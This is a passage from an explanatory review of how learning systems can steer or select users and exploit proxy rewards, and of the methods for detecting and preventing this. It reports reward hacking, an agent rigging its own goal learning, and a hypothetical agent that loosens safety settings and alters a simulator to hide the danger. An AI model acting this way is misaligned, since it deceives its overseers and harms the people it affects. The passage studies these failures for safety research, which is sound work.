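The new model predicts the holdout readers slightly worse than the old one did. Its loss is 0.19 bits lower when each model is tested on its own readers, but only because the two groups of readers differ.

Some of that difference may come from the pages the groups see rather than from the readers themselves. To check, the company can occasionally show both groups the same randomly assembled page. If the new model's readers still choose more news, either their tastes have changed or a different mix of people has stayed.

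When readers leave during an experiment, it can be hard to tell whether the new model changed people's tastes or only changed who stayed. Suppose each group starts with 1,000 readers. On the shared page, the 960 who remain in the holdout group pick news 70% of the time, and the 880 who remain with the new model pick it 80% of the time. Since the missing readers might all have picked sport or all picked news, the news share among the original readers is between 67% and 71% in the holdout group and between 70% and 82% with the new model. These ranges overlap, so the new model may have driven away sports fans without changing anyone's taste. The company should therefore follow everyone it assigned and try to survey those who left.

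Even a good holdout can't show how preferences would shift naturally, because every page people see has some influence on them. Carroll and colleagues therefore had to estimate natural preference shifts separately. Like the experiments on social media feeds, a holdout also can't detect changes in what people write, because those changes reach both groups.

### Entropy and departures

A company can also track the entropy of each reader's choices on the shared page. If entropy falls faster among readers who get the new model than in the holdout group, the model is probably making readers more predictable. The comparison matters because people also settle into habits on their own.

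Entropy tends to be too low when it is measured from only a few choices. Someone who chooses evenly between news and sport has an entropy of 1 bit, but if she makes only two choices, half the time they will be the same and her measured entropy will be zero. The average measurement is 0.5 bits from two choices and 0.92 from ten. Readers who click less therefore look more predictable, and a fair comparison has to use the same number of choices for everyone. Entropy also misses some steering. If the service moves a reader from 70% news to 70% sport, her entropy doesn't change.

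Selection is easier to detect if the company keeps a list of its original readers and reports the prediction loss separately for those who stay. In the earlier example where the evenly divided readers cancelled their subscriptions, the loss for those who stayed would not have changed. The company can also check whether the people who left had been unusually hard to predict.

### Performative power

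Besides asking what a model has done to people, an investigator can ask how much a company is able to do. A company's *performative power*, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain it, is the largest average change in people's data that any one action from a given list would cause:

*P* = maximum over actions *f* of the average over people *u* of dist(*z*(*u*), *z_f*(*u*))

Here *z*(*u*) is the data that person *u* would produce if nothing changed, *z_f*(*u*) is the data she would produce after action *f*, and dist is the expected difference between them. The investigator chooses the actions and the measure of difference, which could be based on clicks, purchases or well-being.

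Because the definition takes the largest effect of any action, an experiment with one action gives a lower bound on a platform's power. Suppose a platform swaps the top two items on a page, and people become 20 percentage points less likely, on average, to click the item that was first. If one person's clicks don't affect another's, the platform's power over clicks is at least 0.2.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a web search experiment that used a browser extension to reorder results. Consistently moving the top result down cut its traffic by up to 66%. They use this figure to estimate Google's influence over a shopping comparison site. If 80% of the site's traffic comes through Google, 70% of that traffic arrives while the site is among the top two results, and the average effect there is four-fifths of 66%, Google can influence about 30% of the site's traffic.

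Under certain conditions, performative power also limits how much a company can lower its prediction loss by steering, so a company with no such power can lower that loss only by learning. In a simple economic model, personalising predictions increases a company's power, while two companies that offer interchangeable services have none.

A high estimate of a company's power to steer people doesn't show that the company uses that power. A low result from one experiment doesn't show that its power is low, since another action might have a larger effect. Experiments on clicks also tend to be short, so they provide little evidence about lasting changes in taste.

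### What stored data can show

Some experiments are unacceptable, such as giving loan applicants random interest rates to see who defaults. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, therefore ask when a company can estimate the effect of its predictions from existing records. Their method trains a new model to predict each outcome from both what the company knew about the person and what it had predicted about her.

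Most software always makes the same prediction from the same information, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the information. Suppose an outcome equals 0.3 times a feature *x* plus 0.4 times the prediction. If the software always predicts *x*, the outcome is 0.7*x*. The records would look the same if the prediction had no effect and the feature's own effect were 0.7, so more data of the same kind can't distinguish the two cases.

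Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three conditions that make it possible to detect how predictions affect people. One is randomness in the predictions. Some organisations add noise to their predictions to protect privacy, so similar people receive different predictions. Comparing these people reveals the effect, but only over the range of predictions that the noise produced.

Another method is to use a prediction rule more complicated than the process it predicts. If the company in the example predicted *x* + *x*², the outcome would be 0.7*x* + 0.4*x*², and the coefficient on the squared term would be the prediction's effect, 0.4. But this works only if the feature's own effect is a straight line. If it also includes a squared term, the estimate will be wrong.

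The remaining condition is that predictions fall into separate categories. Perdomo mentions that school counsellors often give extra attention to students whose predicted probability is below a fixed threshold. Students just above and just below the threshold are nearly alike, so a sudden difference in their outcomes is probably due to the prediction. To draw conclusions about students far from the threshold, the researcher has to assume that the effects of the prediction and of everything else add together.

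In simulations based on census income data, each of these conditions allowed the method to predict outcomes under a new model. When the method couldn't identify the effect, including the old predictions gave worse results than leaving them out.

In all these cases, the company must have recorded its predictions as well as the outcomes. The method also assumes that predictions change outcomes but not the features that later predictions use. That may be reasonable for a single exam result, but a news service learns about a reader mainly from her past clicks, which its earlier predictions influenced. The method cannot detect selection either, because it assumes that the mix of people stays the same.

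### The average belief

Chatbots that guess a user's type often have no outcome to check their guesses against. If users' types are fixed, a simple check can still catch some false certainty. The check is derived here from elementary probability, not taken from a published study, and nobody has tested it in this form on a real system.

Let *P*(*k*) be the share of users who are of type *k*, and let *e* be everything the system has observed about a user. If its beliefs are sound, it gives type *k* the probability *P*(*k* | *e*), which is the share of users with that evidence who really are of type *k*. Averaging over all the evidence that users might provide gives

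Σ *P*(*e*) *P*(*k* | *e*) = Σ *P*(*k* and *e*) = *P*(*k*)

The system's average belief across users must therefore match the true share of each type. Evidence can change its belief about any one person, but these changes must cancel out across users.

In the example of the two imaginary teachers, half of the students are hands-on learners. After one teacher asks a good question, the classifier gives half of the class a 90% chance of being hands-on and the other half 10%, an average of 50%. The other teacher talks about hands-on activities to everyone, which raises the average to 95%, 45 points too high. To detect this, the developer needs to know only the share of hands-on learners, perhaps from a survey, and not each student's type. With 400 students, the standard error of the average is at most 2.5 points, so even a fairly small bias would show.

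A developer who doesn't know the true share can compare the system's average belief at the start and end of the same conversations. If the average drifts, the system's beliefs were unsound at some point or the users have changed. The average has to include everyone who began a conversation, even people who gave up, because otherwise departures could shift it. Comparing the average among the remaining users with the original shares can reveal selection.

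The check misses errors that cancel. A classifier that gives every storytelling student a 95% chance of being a hands-on learner, and everybody else a 5% chance, has an average of exactly 50%. One that gives everyone a 50% chance also passes, though it has learned nothing. And if the teacher turns the students into hands-on learners, an average of 95% may be correct, so the check can't distinguish steering the students from being falsely certain about them. In Perdomo's terms, this is the test where *c* is always 1, the weakest in the collection.

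### Correlation and the regret gap

Developers can also check for a gap while they train a model. Wang and colleagues define the *proxy gap* as an answer's true value minus its proxy score. To tell whether training is favouring answers whose scores exceed their true value, a developer needs either the true values of some answers or an indirect sign of the gap.

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, deliberately trained a model on a bad proxy and compared several warning signs. They used Qwen3-8B, an open language model, and 16 kinds of yes-or-no legal question. The proxy rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, regardless of whether the answer was right. They separately recorded a true reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer.

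One of their measures is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over a moving window of recent answers. They take a value near 1 as healthy and a value near or below zero as a warning. Another is the *regret gap*:

regret gap = (rise in proxy reward) − α × (rise in true reward)

The researchers calculate both rises from smoothed averages. The constant α converts true reward into proxy reward. They estimate it from the first tenth of training, during which they assume the two rewards move together.

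The average proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. At the end, the correlation was −0.020 and the regret gap was 1.097. On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 50% to 7.2%, mainly because the share of responses with a usable answer fell from 90% to 10.9%.

The model's responses may have been cut off before the answer, rather than the model having learned to avoid answering. Sahoo and Shenk had limited responses to 256 *tokens* (words or parts of words) and asked for the answer at the end. Because the proxy rewarded length, the responses grew until they reached the limit. The researchers acknowledge that they can't distinguish between the two explanations. They also trained the model only once, so another run might have given different figures.

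The reported figures show problems with both the true reward and the regret gap as measures. Before training, 50% of responses were right and about 40% were wrong, for a true reward of about 0.10. After training, about 7% were right and 4% were wrong, for a true reward of about 0.03. The true reward hardly changed, even though the model became almost useless. Most of the regret gap came from the rise in the proxy, so the gap would have been nearly as large if accuracy had stayed at 50%.

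The assumption behind α, that the proxy and the true reward move together early in training, is also doubtful here. Accuracy on 84 questions fell from 50% to 44% to 33% across three checkpoints within the first tenth of training, so the two may already have been diverging during that period.

A drop in the correlation between proxy and true reward can also be a false alarm. Suppose the true reward equals the proxy plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. At the start of training, the proxy scores also have a standard deviation of 1, so the correlation is 1/√2, or 0.71. Training then makes the answers more alike, which cuts the standard deviation of the proxy scores to 0.2. The correlation falls to 0.2/√1.04, or 0.20, even though each extra point of proxy still corresponds to one extra point of true reward on average.

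The slope of true reward against proxy is a better measure in this example because it stays at 1, but it is hard to estimate once the scores are close together. With a window of 128 answers, its standard error rises from 0.09 to 0.44.

The regret gap can also raise a false alarm with this proxy. If neither reward has a trend in the first tenth of training, the formula for α (the covariance of the two rewards divided by the variance of the true one) gives ½. If both rewards then rise by 2, the regret gap is 2 − ½ × 2, or 1, which is almost what Sahoo and Shenk measured for their bad proxy.

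Sahoo and Shenk also designed a score for how much a response merely looks like a lawyer's work, using the same three features as the proxy. The score rose from 0.84 to 0.98 and then could hardly distinguish one response from another, because length dominated it and nearly every response had reached the maximum length. A separate check tested whether citations had a plausible form. All 12 case names it found in one set of trained responses passed, including "Boxx v. Long", which appeared five times, but nobody had looked any of them up in a case database. Sahoo and Shenk conclude that a warning measure has to be independent of the proxy it monitors.

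### Disagreement and outliers

True values are often too expensive to collect throughout training, so some methods look for answers that a reward model is likely to score wrongly. One method uses an *ensemble*, a group of reward models trained with different random starting points or data. If their scores for an answer differ widely, the models probably had too little relevant training data to score it reliably. The developer can have a person review such answers, or use the lowest score in the group as the reward.

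Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested such cautious scoring in a setup like Gao and colleagues', where a larger model supplies the true score. Cautious scoring almost eliminated overoptimisation for best-of-*n* selection and reduced it for reinforcement learning. But Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles don't eliminate reward hacking, because their members often make similar mistakes.

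Disagreement between reward models reflects only the errors they don't share. Suppose each of five models has a shared error with a standard deviation of 1 and a separate error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging their scores reduces the standard deviation of the separate errors to about 0.22 but leaves that of the shared error at 1. If all five models learned from people who like flattery, they may all give a flattering answer a high score.

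In *InfoRM*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) train a single reward model to compress each answer into an internal representation that should keep only what helps to predict human preferences. They found that answers from an overoptimised language model tended to be outliers in this representation, far from the answers the language model gave before reinforcement learning. They use these distances to calculate a warning score, the *cluster separation index*.

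Outlier detection can flag good answers, since a model that finds a better way to explain something may also produce unusual representations. It can also miss bad answers. As Wang and colleagues point out, a reward model can give a valid proof and a fabricated one the same score because it discards the information that distinguishes them. If its internal representation discards that information too, measuring distances won't recover it.

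### When to stop

Another approach is to stop training before the true reward can fall. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule for doing this without observing the true reward. The paper describes a system's behaviour by how often it takes each action in each situation, giving less weight to later actions. The system's total reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies. Each reward function therefore corresponds to a direction in the space of possible behaviours, and there is some angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's.

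Training at first moves straight in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if the angle between the two is less than 90°. But an action's frequency can't fall below zero, so training eventually reaches an edge of the possible behaviours and has to turn along it. Moving along the edge may lower the true reward.

Suppose the path now makes an angle φ with the proxy, and the true reward is at most an angle θ from the proxy. In the worst case the two angles add, and the true reward rises only if φ + θ is less than 90°, or equivalently if cos φ is greater than sin θ. Cos φ is how fast the proxy rises per unit of change in behaviour, as a fraction of its fastest possible rate. The developer can measure this, and should stop when it falls below sin θ. If θ is 30°, the developer should stop when the proxy's rate of increase falls below half its maximum.

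Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial environments such as grids and branching trees. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of about 30,000 cases without the rule, and never fell with it. But the rule often stopped training while the true reward was still rising, which lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

The guarantee also depends on knowing an upper limit for the angle. If the developer sets this limit too low, the rule may offer no protection in the worst case. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements or from how the proxy was learned. The proof assumes that the true reward stays fixed, so an angle measured before training may mean little if the software changes what people want during training.

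### Testing the detectors

Researchers have begun to build benchmarks for detecting this gap, mostly with computer code, where cheating is relatively easy to establish. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the automatic tests for programming tasks so that they contradict the written instructions. A program that follows the instructions should fail these tests, so any program that passes has taken a shortcut.

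Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, collected 517 records of coding work, some of which contained one of 54 kinds of reward hack. The best language model they tested detected 63% of the hacks when it could compare several records, and 45% when it judged each record separately.

Neither benchmark includes a person whom a system could steer, so good results wouldn't show that a detector can recognise steering. But a developer could adapt the idea behind *ImpossibleBench* to test for false certainty, by giving a chatbot conversations that contain no evidence of the user's type and checking whether it becomes confident anyway. Krueger and colleagues' unit tests for hidden incentives also create a situation in which the wrong behaviour is easy to recognise. Wang and colleagues warn that fixed benchmarks aren't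 enough, and a developer who repeatedly selects models by their benchmark scores has made those scores another proxy.

The methods need different information and cover different routes to a misleading score, as the table shows.

| Method | What it needs | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration tests | Recorded outcomes | False certainty | Steering and selection |
| Randomised holdout with a shared test page | A comparison group and a record of everyone assigned | Steering, and selection through unequal departures | Effects that also reach the holdout group |
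| Entropy of choices | Equal numbers of choices and a comparison group | Steering that makes people more predictable | Steering from one taste to another |
| Loss among those who stay | A list of the original users | Selection | Steering and false certainty |
| Performative power | An experiment with at least one action | The ability to steer | Whether the company uses it |
| Predicting from predictions | Recorded predictions and suitable variation in them | Effects of predictions on outcomes | Selection and changes in users' features |
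| Average belief | The true share of each type, or beliefs at two times | One-sided false certainty, and some selection | Errors that cancel |
| Rolling correlation | Regular samples of the true reward | A weakening link between proxy and target | Whether the cause is harmful |
| Regret gap | Samples of the true reward and a reliable early period | Proxy gains without matching true gains | Whether the target has stalled or collapsed |
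| Reward-model ensemble | Several reward models | Answers on which the models disagree | Errors the models share |
| Outlier detection | A suitable internal representation | Unusual answers that exploit the proxy | Bad answers that look ordinary |
| Early stopping | A limit on the angle between proxy and target | The point where further training could do harm | Harm when the limit is wrong or preferences change |

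## Which designs take away the incentive to change people, and what do they cost?

Before designers can remove a system's incentive to change people, they have to decide which changes they want to prevent. A collision warning predicts that a driver will hit the car in front, and it works when she brakes and the prediction turns out false. Nobody would want an engineer to redesign it to leave drivers' behaviour alone. A news feed that gradually narrows a reader's interests also changes what a person does, but most people would call that damage.

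Kim and Perdomo (2023), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, study predictions that are meant to change outcomes. Their main example is early-warning software, which American schools use to find students who may not graduate. If the help these students get works, the predictions look wrong, as with the hospital readmission forecasts. Kim and Perdomo therefore separate forecasting, where the loss is the squared error, from steering towards a good result, where the loss depends only on the outcome.

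The two can lead to opposite decisions. In this invented example, the software must label a student "at risk" (a prediction of 0), which gets her tutoring, or "on track" (a prediction of 1), which gets her nothing.

| Label | Chance of graduating | Forecasting loss | Steering loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| At risk | 80% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| On track | 70% | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Software trained for accuracy would label her on track, because that label is right more often, and she would lose the tutoring.

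Kim and Perdomo propose learning a model of how each possible decision affects the outcome. A school could then apply whichever loss it chose without retraining the model. They prove that a fairly simple model can support near-optimal decisions for many losses, even if the true effects of decisions are very complicated. But they assume that a label affects only whether the student graduates, not her background or past test scores, and that the outcome is yes or no. Their learning method also needs data from randomly assigned decisions, so during the trial some students who need tutoring won't get it.

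The approach suits schools because nearly everybody agrees that graduating is good. A news service could use a similar model to work out how to turn someone into a sports reader, but not to decide whether it should. The assumption that predictions don't change people's features also fails for readers, as it did for estimates from stored data.

### Whose preferences should count?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) looks for a general standard. It models a person as having several possible mental states, each with its own reward function that scores everything the system might do. A case is *normatively ambiguous* if no way for the system to behave is best by all the reward functions.

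In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he never wants to see them, even if he would later become a believer. Once he believes them, he always wants to see them. The first one scores −100 by his preferences at the time, and each later one scores +100. A system that adds up his reactions as they occur will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

Most people would side with the original Bob. But Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence can seem desirable in a different story with the same mathematical structure. For example, the same numbers could describe a man who dreads exercise and comes to love it. A designer therefore can't always tell good influence from bad by the rewards alone.

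They compare eight standards.

| Standard | How it judges the system | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | By the person's preferences at each moment | Rewards making her easier to satisfy |
| Final | By her preferences at the end | Rewards any influence she ends up approving of |
| Initial | By her preferences at the start | Can lock them in, or leave her later self miserable |
| Natural shifts | By the preferences she would have had without the system | Rules out improving on those preferences, and can still reward influence |
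| Constrained real-time | By her current preferences, but the system must leave their natural course unchanged | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic | By her reaction to the next step only | Permits quick manipulation and makes the system less useful |
| Privileged | By one set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every possible self must do at least as well as under inaction | Often permits only inaction |

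The preference-shift penalty tested on simulated users combined the real-time, initial and natural-shift standards. No single standard determines the result alone, but somebody still has to choose how much weight to give each one.

An assistant that judges outcomes by a person's initial preferences can still have a reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, unhappy. Satisfying that ambition requires him to live as a poet, and living that way changes his preferences.

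Shortening the system's horizon is also only a partial solution. A myopic system will choose clickbait because the loss of trust comes later. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. A longer horizon can therefore remove one kind of harmful influence and introduce another.

Carroll and colleagues propose the last standard in the table themselves. A system may influence someone only if the result is at least as good as if the system had done nothing, judged by every set of preferences she could come to have. The designer then excludes any remaining option that could be improved by one set of preferences without becoming worse by another. A collision warning passes because the driver would approve of it whether or not it had changed her. A feed that turns a general reader into someone who reads only about sport fails if, by her original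 preferences, no feed would have been better.

The strongest objection is that this design gives every possible self a veto, including one that only manipulation could produce. In Bob's case, the believer he might become would object to a system that did only good by the original Bob's standards, and inaction is the only policy that no possible Bob would veto. Carroll and colleagues accept this, but reply that if a system has no clearly good actions available, its designers should ask whether to build it at all.

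Inaction is also hard to define for a feed, which has to show something. The baseline could be stories shown at random, in order of publication or as chosen by last year's software, and a reader would develop differently under each. Carroll and colleagues say that designers should be more cautious about influence where the baseline is unclear. They assume throughout that the designer knows everyone's possible preferences and how those preferences change, so real designers face a harder problem. Their reason for optimism is that people manage to help one another acceptably without having settled these questions.

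### Answers that the learner can't choose

After a designer picks a standard, the system still has to learn what that standard recommends. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their goal while pursuing it. Such an agent may be able to influence which goal it learns.

Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a child who will take up whichever career a parent recommends. Banking is worth 10 points to a child who has been told to be a banker, and medicine is worth 1 to a child who has been told to be a doctor. If the child knows that her mother will say banking and her father medicine, she can choose her goal by choosing whom to ask. They call this learning process *riggable*, because the learner's behaviour can shift the goal it ends up with on average.

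Suppose instead that the parents agree, but the child doesn't know what they think. Whichever parent she asks, she learns an answer that was already settled. A process is *uninfluenceable* if the goal depends only on facts about the world that the learner can't alter.

A weaker property is being *unriggable*, which means that the learner can't shift the average goal. Like the check on a classifier's average belief, it can miss changes that cancel out. In another example, an agent's goal is to win a game of chess, and a coin toss decides whether it will play white or black. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the goals, so that it will be rewarded if its opponent wins. The chance that the agent will be rewarded for a white victory is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent will still choose to swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

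Armstrong and colleagues tested the career example in a small grid, where a simulated agent could walk to either parent, to some money or to a stethoscope. The agent lost 0.1 points for every step. They took the mother's answer as the correct one and compared an ordinary learner with one whose goal was whatever the mother would say if asked.

| What the parents would say | What the ordinary learner does | Its true reward | The other learner's reward |
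|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banking, father medicine | Asks the mother, although the answer is certain, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both medicine | Avoids asking and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer equally likely from each | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

The middle row is the most worrying because the ordinary learner has an incentive not to ask. If it asks nobody, its goal remains an even mixture of the two careers, and taking the money earns 5 points (half of 10). Asking would replace that goal with one under which it could earn only 1 point.

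The remedy is to define the goal by what would have happened without the learner's interference. Armstrong and colleagues imagine telling an agent to maximise whatever reward people will describe in a letter in an hour's time. The agent could then write the letter itself. If its goal is instead whatever people would have written had they never switched it on, it gains nothing by forging the letter. A news service could similarly define a reader's interests as what she would have said they were without its recommendations, and estimate them using a holdout group that doesn't receive any. The grounded rewards for chatbots were protected in a similar way, because each simulated student's learning style was fixed before the conversation began.

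This protection reduces flexibility. Armstrong and colleagues write that a learning process people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable", so designers have to set the rules precisely in advance. This is a serious objection because designers usually discover their mistakes only after a system is in use. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromises that are almost unriggable but easier to modify, though they don't offer one.

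An uninfluenceable goal also doesn't stop the system from changing people. The poet's assistant could have his original ambition as its fixed goal and still change what he wants.

### Ignoring gains that pass through the person

Farquhar and colleagues remove the incentive differently, by dividing the world into ordinary parts, which the designer can safely reward the system for affecting, and *delicate* ones. Something is delicate if it is hard to say how it ought to be and easy to damage on purpose, as a person's political beliefs may be. The system gets credit for the effects of its actions, except those that pass through the delicate part.

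To calculate this *path-specific objective*, the designer compares two versions of the person:

ordinary score = reward for the action, given the person as the action leaves her

path-specific score = reward for the action, given the person as a default action would have left her

In the paper's example, a robot is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short one 10, but a man is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes him into the river and collects the 10 points. The path-specific score is calculated as if he were still standing there, so the robot gains nothing by pushing him and takes the long path. If the robot knocks him in by accident, it does use the short path, because it can respond to a change it had no incentive to cause.

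The same calculation removes the incentive for the earlier plan to turn a mixed reader into a news reader. A path-specific score would predict her later clicks from the tastes she would have had without the plan, so it would still count the clicks lost in the first month but not the later gain.

Farquhar and colleagues estimated those tastes in the toy news service in three ways, by simulating what random recommendations would have done, by assuming a simple rule for how tastes develop, and by freezing each user's tastes as they were at the start. Simulating random recommendations reduced drift slightly more than the other two methods, and all three added less than 15% to training time. The company gives up whatever it would have earned by changing people, which is 9 points out of 10 in the ice-cream example.

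The method didn't treat users' loyalty as delicate, since a service may reasonably try to earn it. As intended, the method barely affected how loyalty changed. It therefore reduced the incentive to steer users but not the incentive to select them, so a real service that used it could still gain by losing its least predictable readers.

People can still change when a system has no incentive to change them, as the remaining drift in the toy news service showed. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method is safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They compare it to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs might be stable in this way, since people already live among competing attempts to influence them. But if the most interesting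 story for a particular reader also radicalises her, a service with no incentive to radicalise anyone will still show it to her. Designers have no general way to prove that something is stable, though they can show by example that it is unstable.

The method also requires engineers to estimate what a reader would have clicked if the service had changed her page but not her tastes. No experiment can measure this directly, except for effects within a single step, so they need a simulator or further assumptions to model it. Context swapping doesn't need such a model, but it only weakens the incentive.

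### Searching less hard

Other designs leave the incentive in place and limit how strongly the system can act on it. In *quantilisation*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, the designer starts with a trusted source of options, such as the stories a human editor might run. The system ranks them by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction *q*, instead of always picking the top one.

If *q* is 10%, no option can become more than ten times as likely as it was in the trusted source. In general, the chance of any kind of bad choice rises by a factor of at most 1/*q*, even if the designer doesn't know which options are bad.

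The earlier example, in which one story in a hundred has a deceptive headline, shows how this works. The figures below are for a very large supply of stories.

| The system picks at random from | Chance of a deceptive story | Upper limit from 1/*q* | Expected worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All stories | 1% | 1% | −0.03 |
| The top 10% | 1.7% | 10% | 1.17 |
| The top 1% | 10% | 100% | 1.41 |
| The top 0.1% | 61% | 100% | −0.82 |

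Picking from the top 1% gives the highest worth here, but the limit gives no useful guarantee at that level. An editor who relied on the guarantee alone would have to pick from nearer the top 10%. That caution gives up a lot of worth when the proxy is good. With no deceptive stories in the supply, the top 10% would average a worth of 1.24, compared with 2.72 for the best of 10,000.

The guarantee is weaker for a series of choices. If a service picks each of 30 recommendations from the top 10%, a particular series can become up to 10³⁰ times as likely. This matters because steering people usually takes a series of recommendations. The service can restore the tenfold limit by ranking whole series and picking one from the top 10%, but it then needs a trusted source of series. That source must also be sound, because if editors' ordinary choices already narrow readers' interests, picking from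 among them will too.

### Staying close to familiar behaviour

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) also starts from behaviour the designer knows, called the *base policy*. A reward counts as a reasonable proxy in the paper if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. *Reward hacking* means optimising such a proxy until the true reward is lower than it was under the base policy.

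This definition excludes a reward that was never related to the target, such as its exact opposite. It also excludes optimisation that has gone past the best result but still improves on the starting point. In the best-of-*n* experiments with reward models, a falling gold score would count as reward hacking only once the answers became worse than the original model's.

In one test by Laidlaw and colleagues, a few self-driving cars influence traffic among human drivers. The true reward is a short total commute, and the proxy is average speed. Speed is a sensible proxy because the two go together under ordinary driving. When the researchers trained the cars to maximise speed alone, the correlation broke down and commutes became longer than under the base policy.

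Their remedy is a penalty for moving away from the base policy, measured by the *chi-squared divergence*:

χ² = Σ (new probability)² / (old probability) − 1

The sum covers every combination of situation and action. The usual penalty for language models compares only the probabilities of actions in a given situation. Laidlaw and colleagues also compare how often the system reaches each situation, because a small change in its actions can lead to very different situations later.

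Chi-squared divergence penalises rare events much more heavily than KL divergence. In the earlier example of heavy-tailed rewards, the two models with KL divergences of 0.22 and 0.0004 bits have chi-squared divergences of about 100,000 and 100 million.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the proxy reward minus a suitable penalty puts a lower limit on the improvement in true reward. A little algebra gives a limit of this kind. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy, and let *r* be their correlation. Then

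proxy = *r* × true reward + √(1 − *r*²) × error

where the error averages zero under the base policy, has a standard deviation of 1 and is uncorrelated with the true reward. Under a new policy, the average error can move away from zero by at most √χ². Rearranging gives

gain in true reward ≥ [gain in proxy − √((1 − *r*²)χ²)] / *r*

Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and a new policy raises the proxy by 0.9 standard deviations. If χ² is 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.375 standard deviations. If the same proxy gain requires a χ² of 4, the guaranteed minimum change is −0.375, so the true reward may have fallen. A stronger correlation reduces the penalty needed.

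The researchers tested the method in simulations of traffic, pandemic policy and blood-sugar control, in training a language model on human preferences, and in a simple grid. Penalties that accounted for the situations reached gave a better true reward in every environment than penalties on actions alone. With action-only penalties, it was sometimes hard to prevent reward hacking and still improve much on the base policy. Chi-squared penalties were usually less sensitive to the chosen strength than KL penalties, and often produced a higher true reward.

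The method requires extra computation, because another neural network must estimate the divergence during training, and it discourages good strategies that differ greatly from familiar ones. It also requires an estimate of the correlation. Laidlaw and colleagues have a reasonable answer to the complaint that nobody knows the true reward, because the designer needs to measure it only under existing behaviour. For example, a news service could survey readers of its current feed before training a new one.

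The harder objection is that the base policy may already have changed people. If the current feed has narrowed its readers' interests over the years, the method will use the result as its standard for comparison. Surveying the readers wouldn't reveal the problem, because their answers would reflect the tastes the feed had given them.

### How much must a proxy contain?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, for a sufficiently capable system, writing a proxy good enough to avoid these limits could take an impossible amount of information. They consider objectives that are fixed in advance and depend only on outcomes, not on how the system brings them about.

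Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold between the values that two kinds of system would produce. A system that acts without any information about the world or its designer's wishes will usually be useless but harmless. A highly capable system that pursues an arbitrary goal may rearrange the world in ways nobody wants. In one of their examples, a programming agent at an electricity company has the goal of reducing recorded outages. It loosens the safety settings that trigger shutdowns, then alters the simulator that would have revealed the danger.

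Their main theorem says that a proxy which avoids catastrophe must contain at least

*D*/*p*

bits of information about the true reward. Here *p* is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. *D* is the KL divergence between two coins. One lands heads with a probability equal to the safety threshold, and the other with a probability slightly above the average value of pursuing an arbitrary goal. *D* is large when safe outcomes are rare. Dividing by *p* allows for the fact that many safe outcomes will turn out to be impossible, so the proxy has to identify plenty of alternatives.

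The theorem requires about 4 million bits when the threshold is 0.5, the second coin lands heads once in a thousand tosses and *p* is one in a million. That is only half a megabyte, roughly the text of a novel. Marklund and colleagues reach far larger amounts by supposing that a single outcome might take terabytes to specify and that the proxy would have to cover millions or billions of them. But finding a safe outcome can take much less information than describing it in full. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, finding one takes about ten bits. The argument's practical force therefore depends on safe outcomes being extraordinarily rare, which Marklund and colleagues assume for the settings they consider but don't measure.

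The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. In practice, a reader who dislikes one celebrity story will probably dislike the next. Marklund and colleagues address this with a second theorem, in which outcomes fall into known groups of equal value. They argue that grouping may not help much, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together, so the number of alternatives needed stays large. The second theorem still assumes that learning about one group reveals nothing about another, and they leave other kinds of generalisation to future work.

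One solution is to limit the system's capability. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however little information a designer can supply, some proxy and some level of optimisation pressure together do better than an uninformed system. They assume a finite number of options and some chance that the best uninformed choices differ in value. In the table of deceptive headlines, too, moderate pressure does better than none or a great deal. The theorem doesn't show how to find a suitable level, and a system held to that level may be unable to do some of what its designers most wanted.

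Marklund and colleagues therefore also recommend updating the proxy by asking people about outcomes as the system encounters them. For software that learns about people, this brings back the problem Armstrong and colleagues identified. A news service that asked its readers every month what they wanted would get a better-informed proxy, but its software could raise its score by influencing their answers. The service could ask only readers in a holdout group, but it would learn what people like its readers want on average, not what any particular reader wants.
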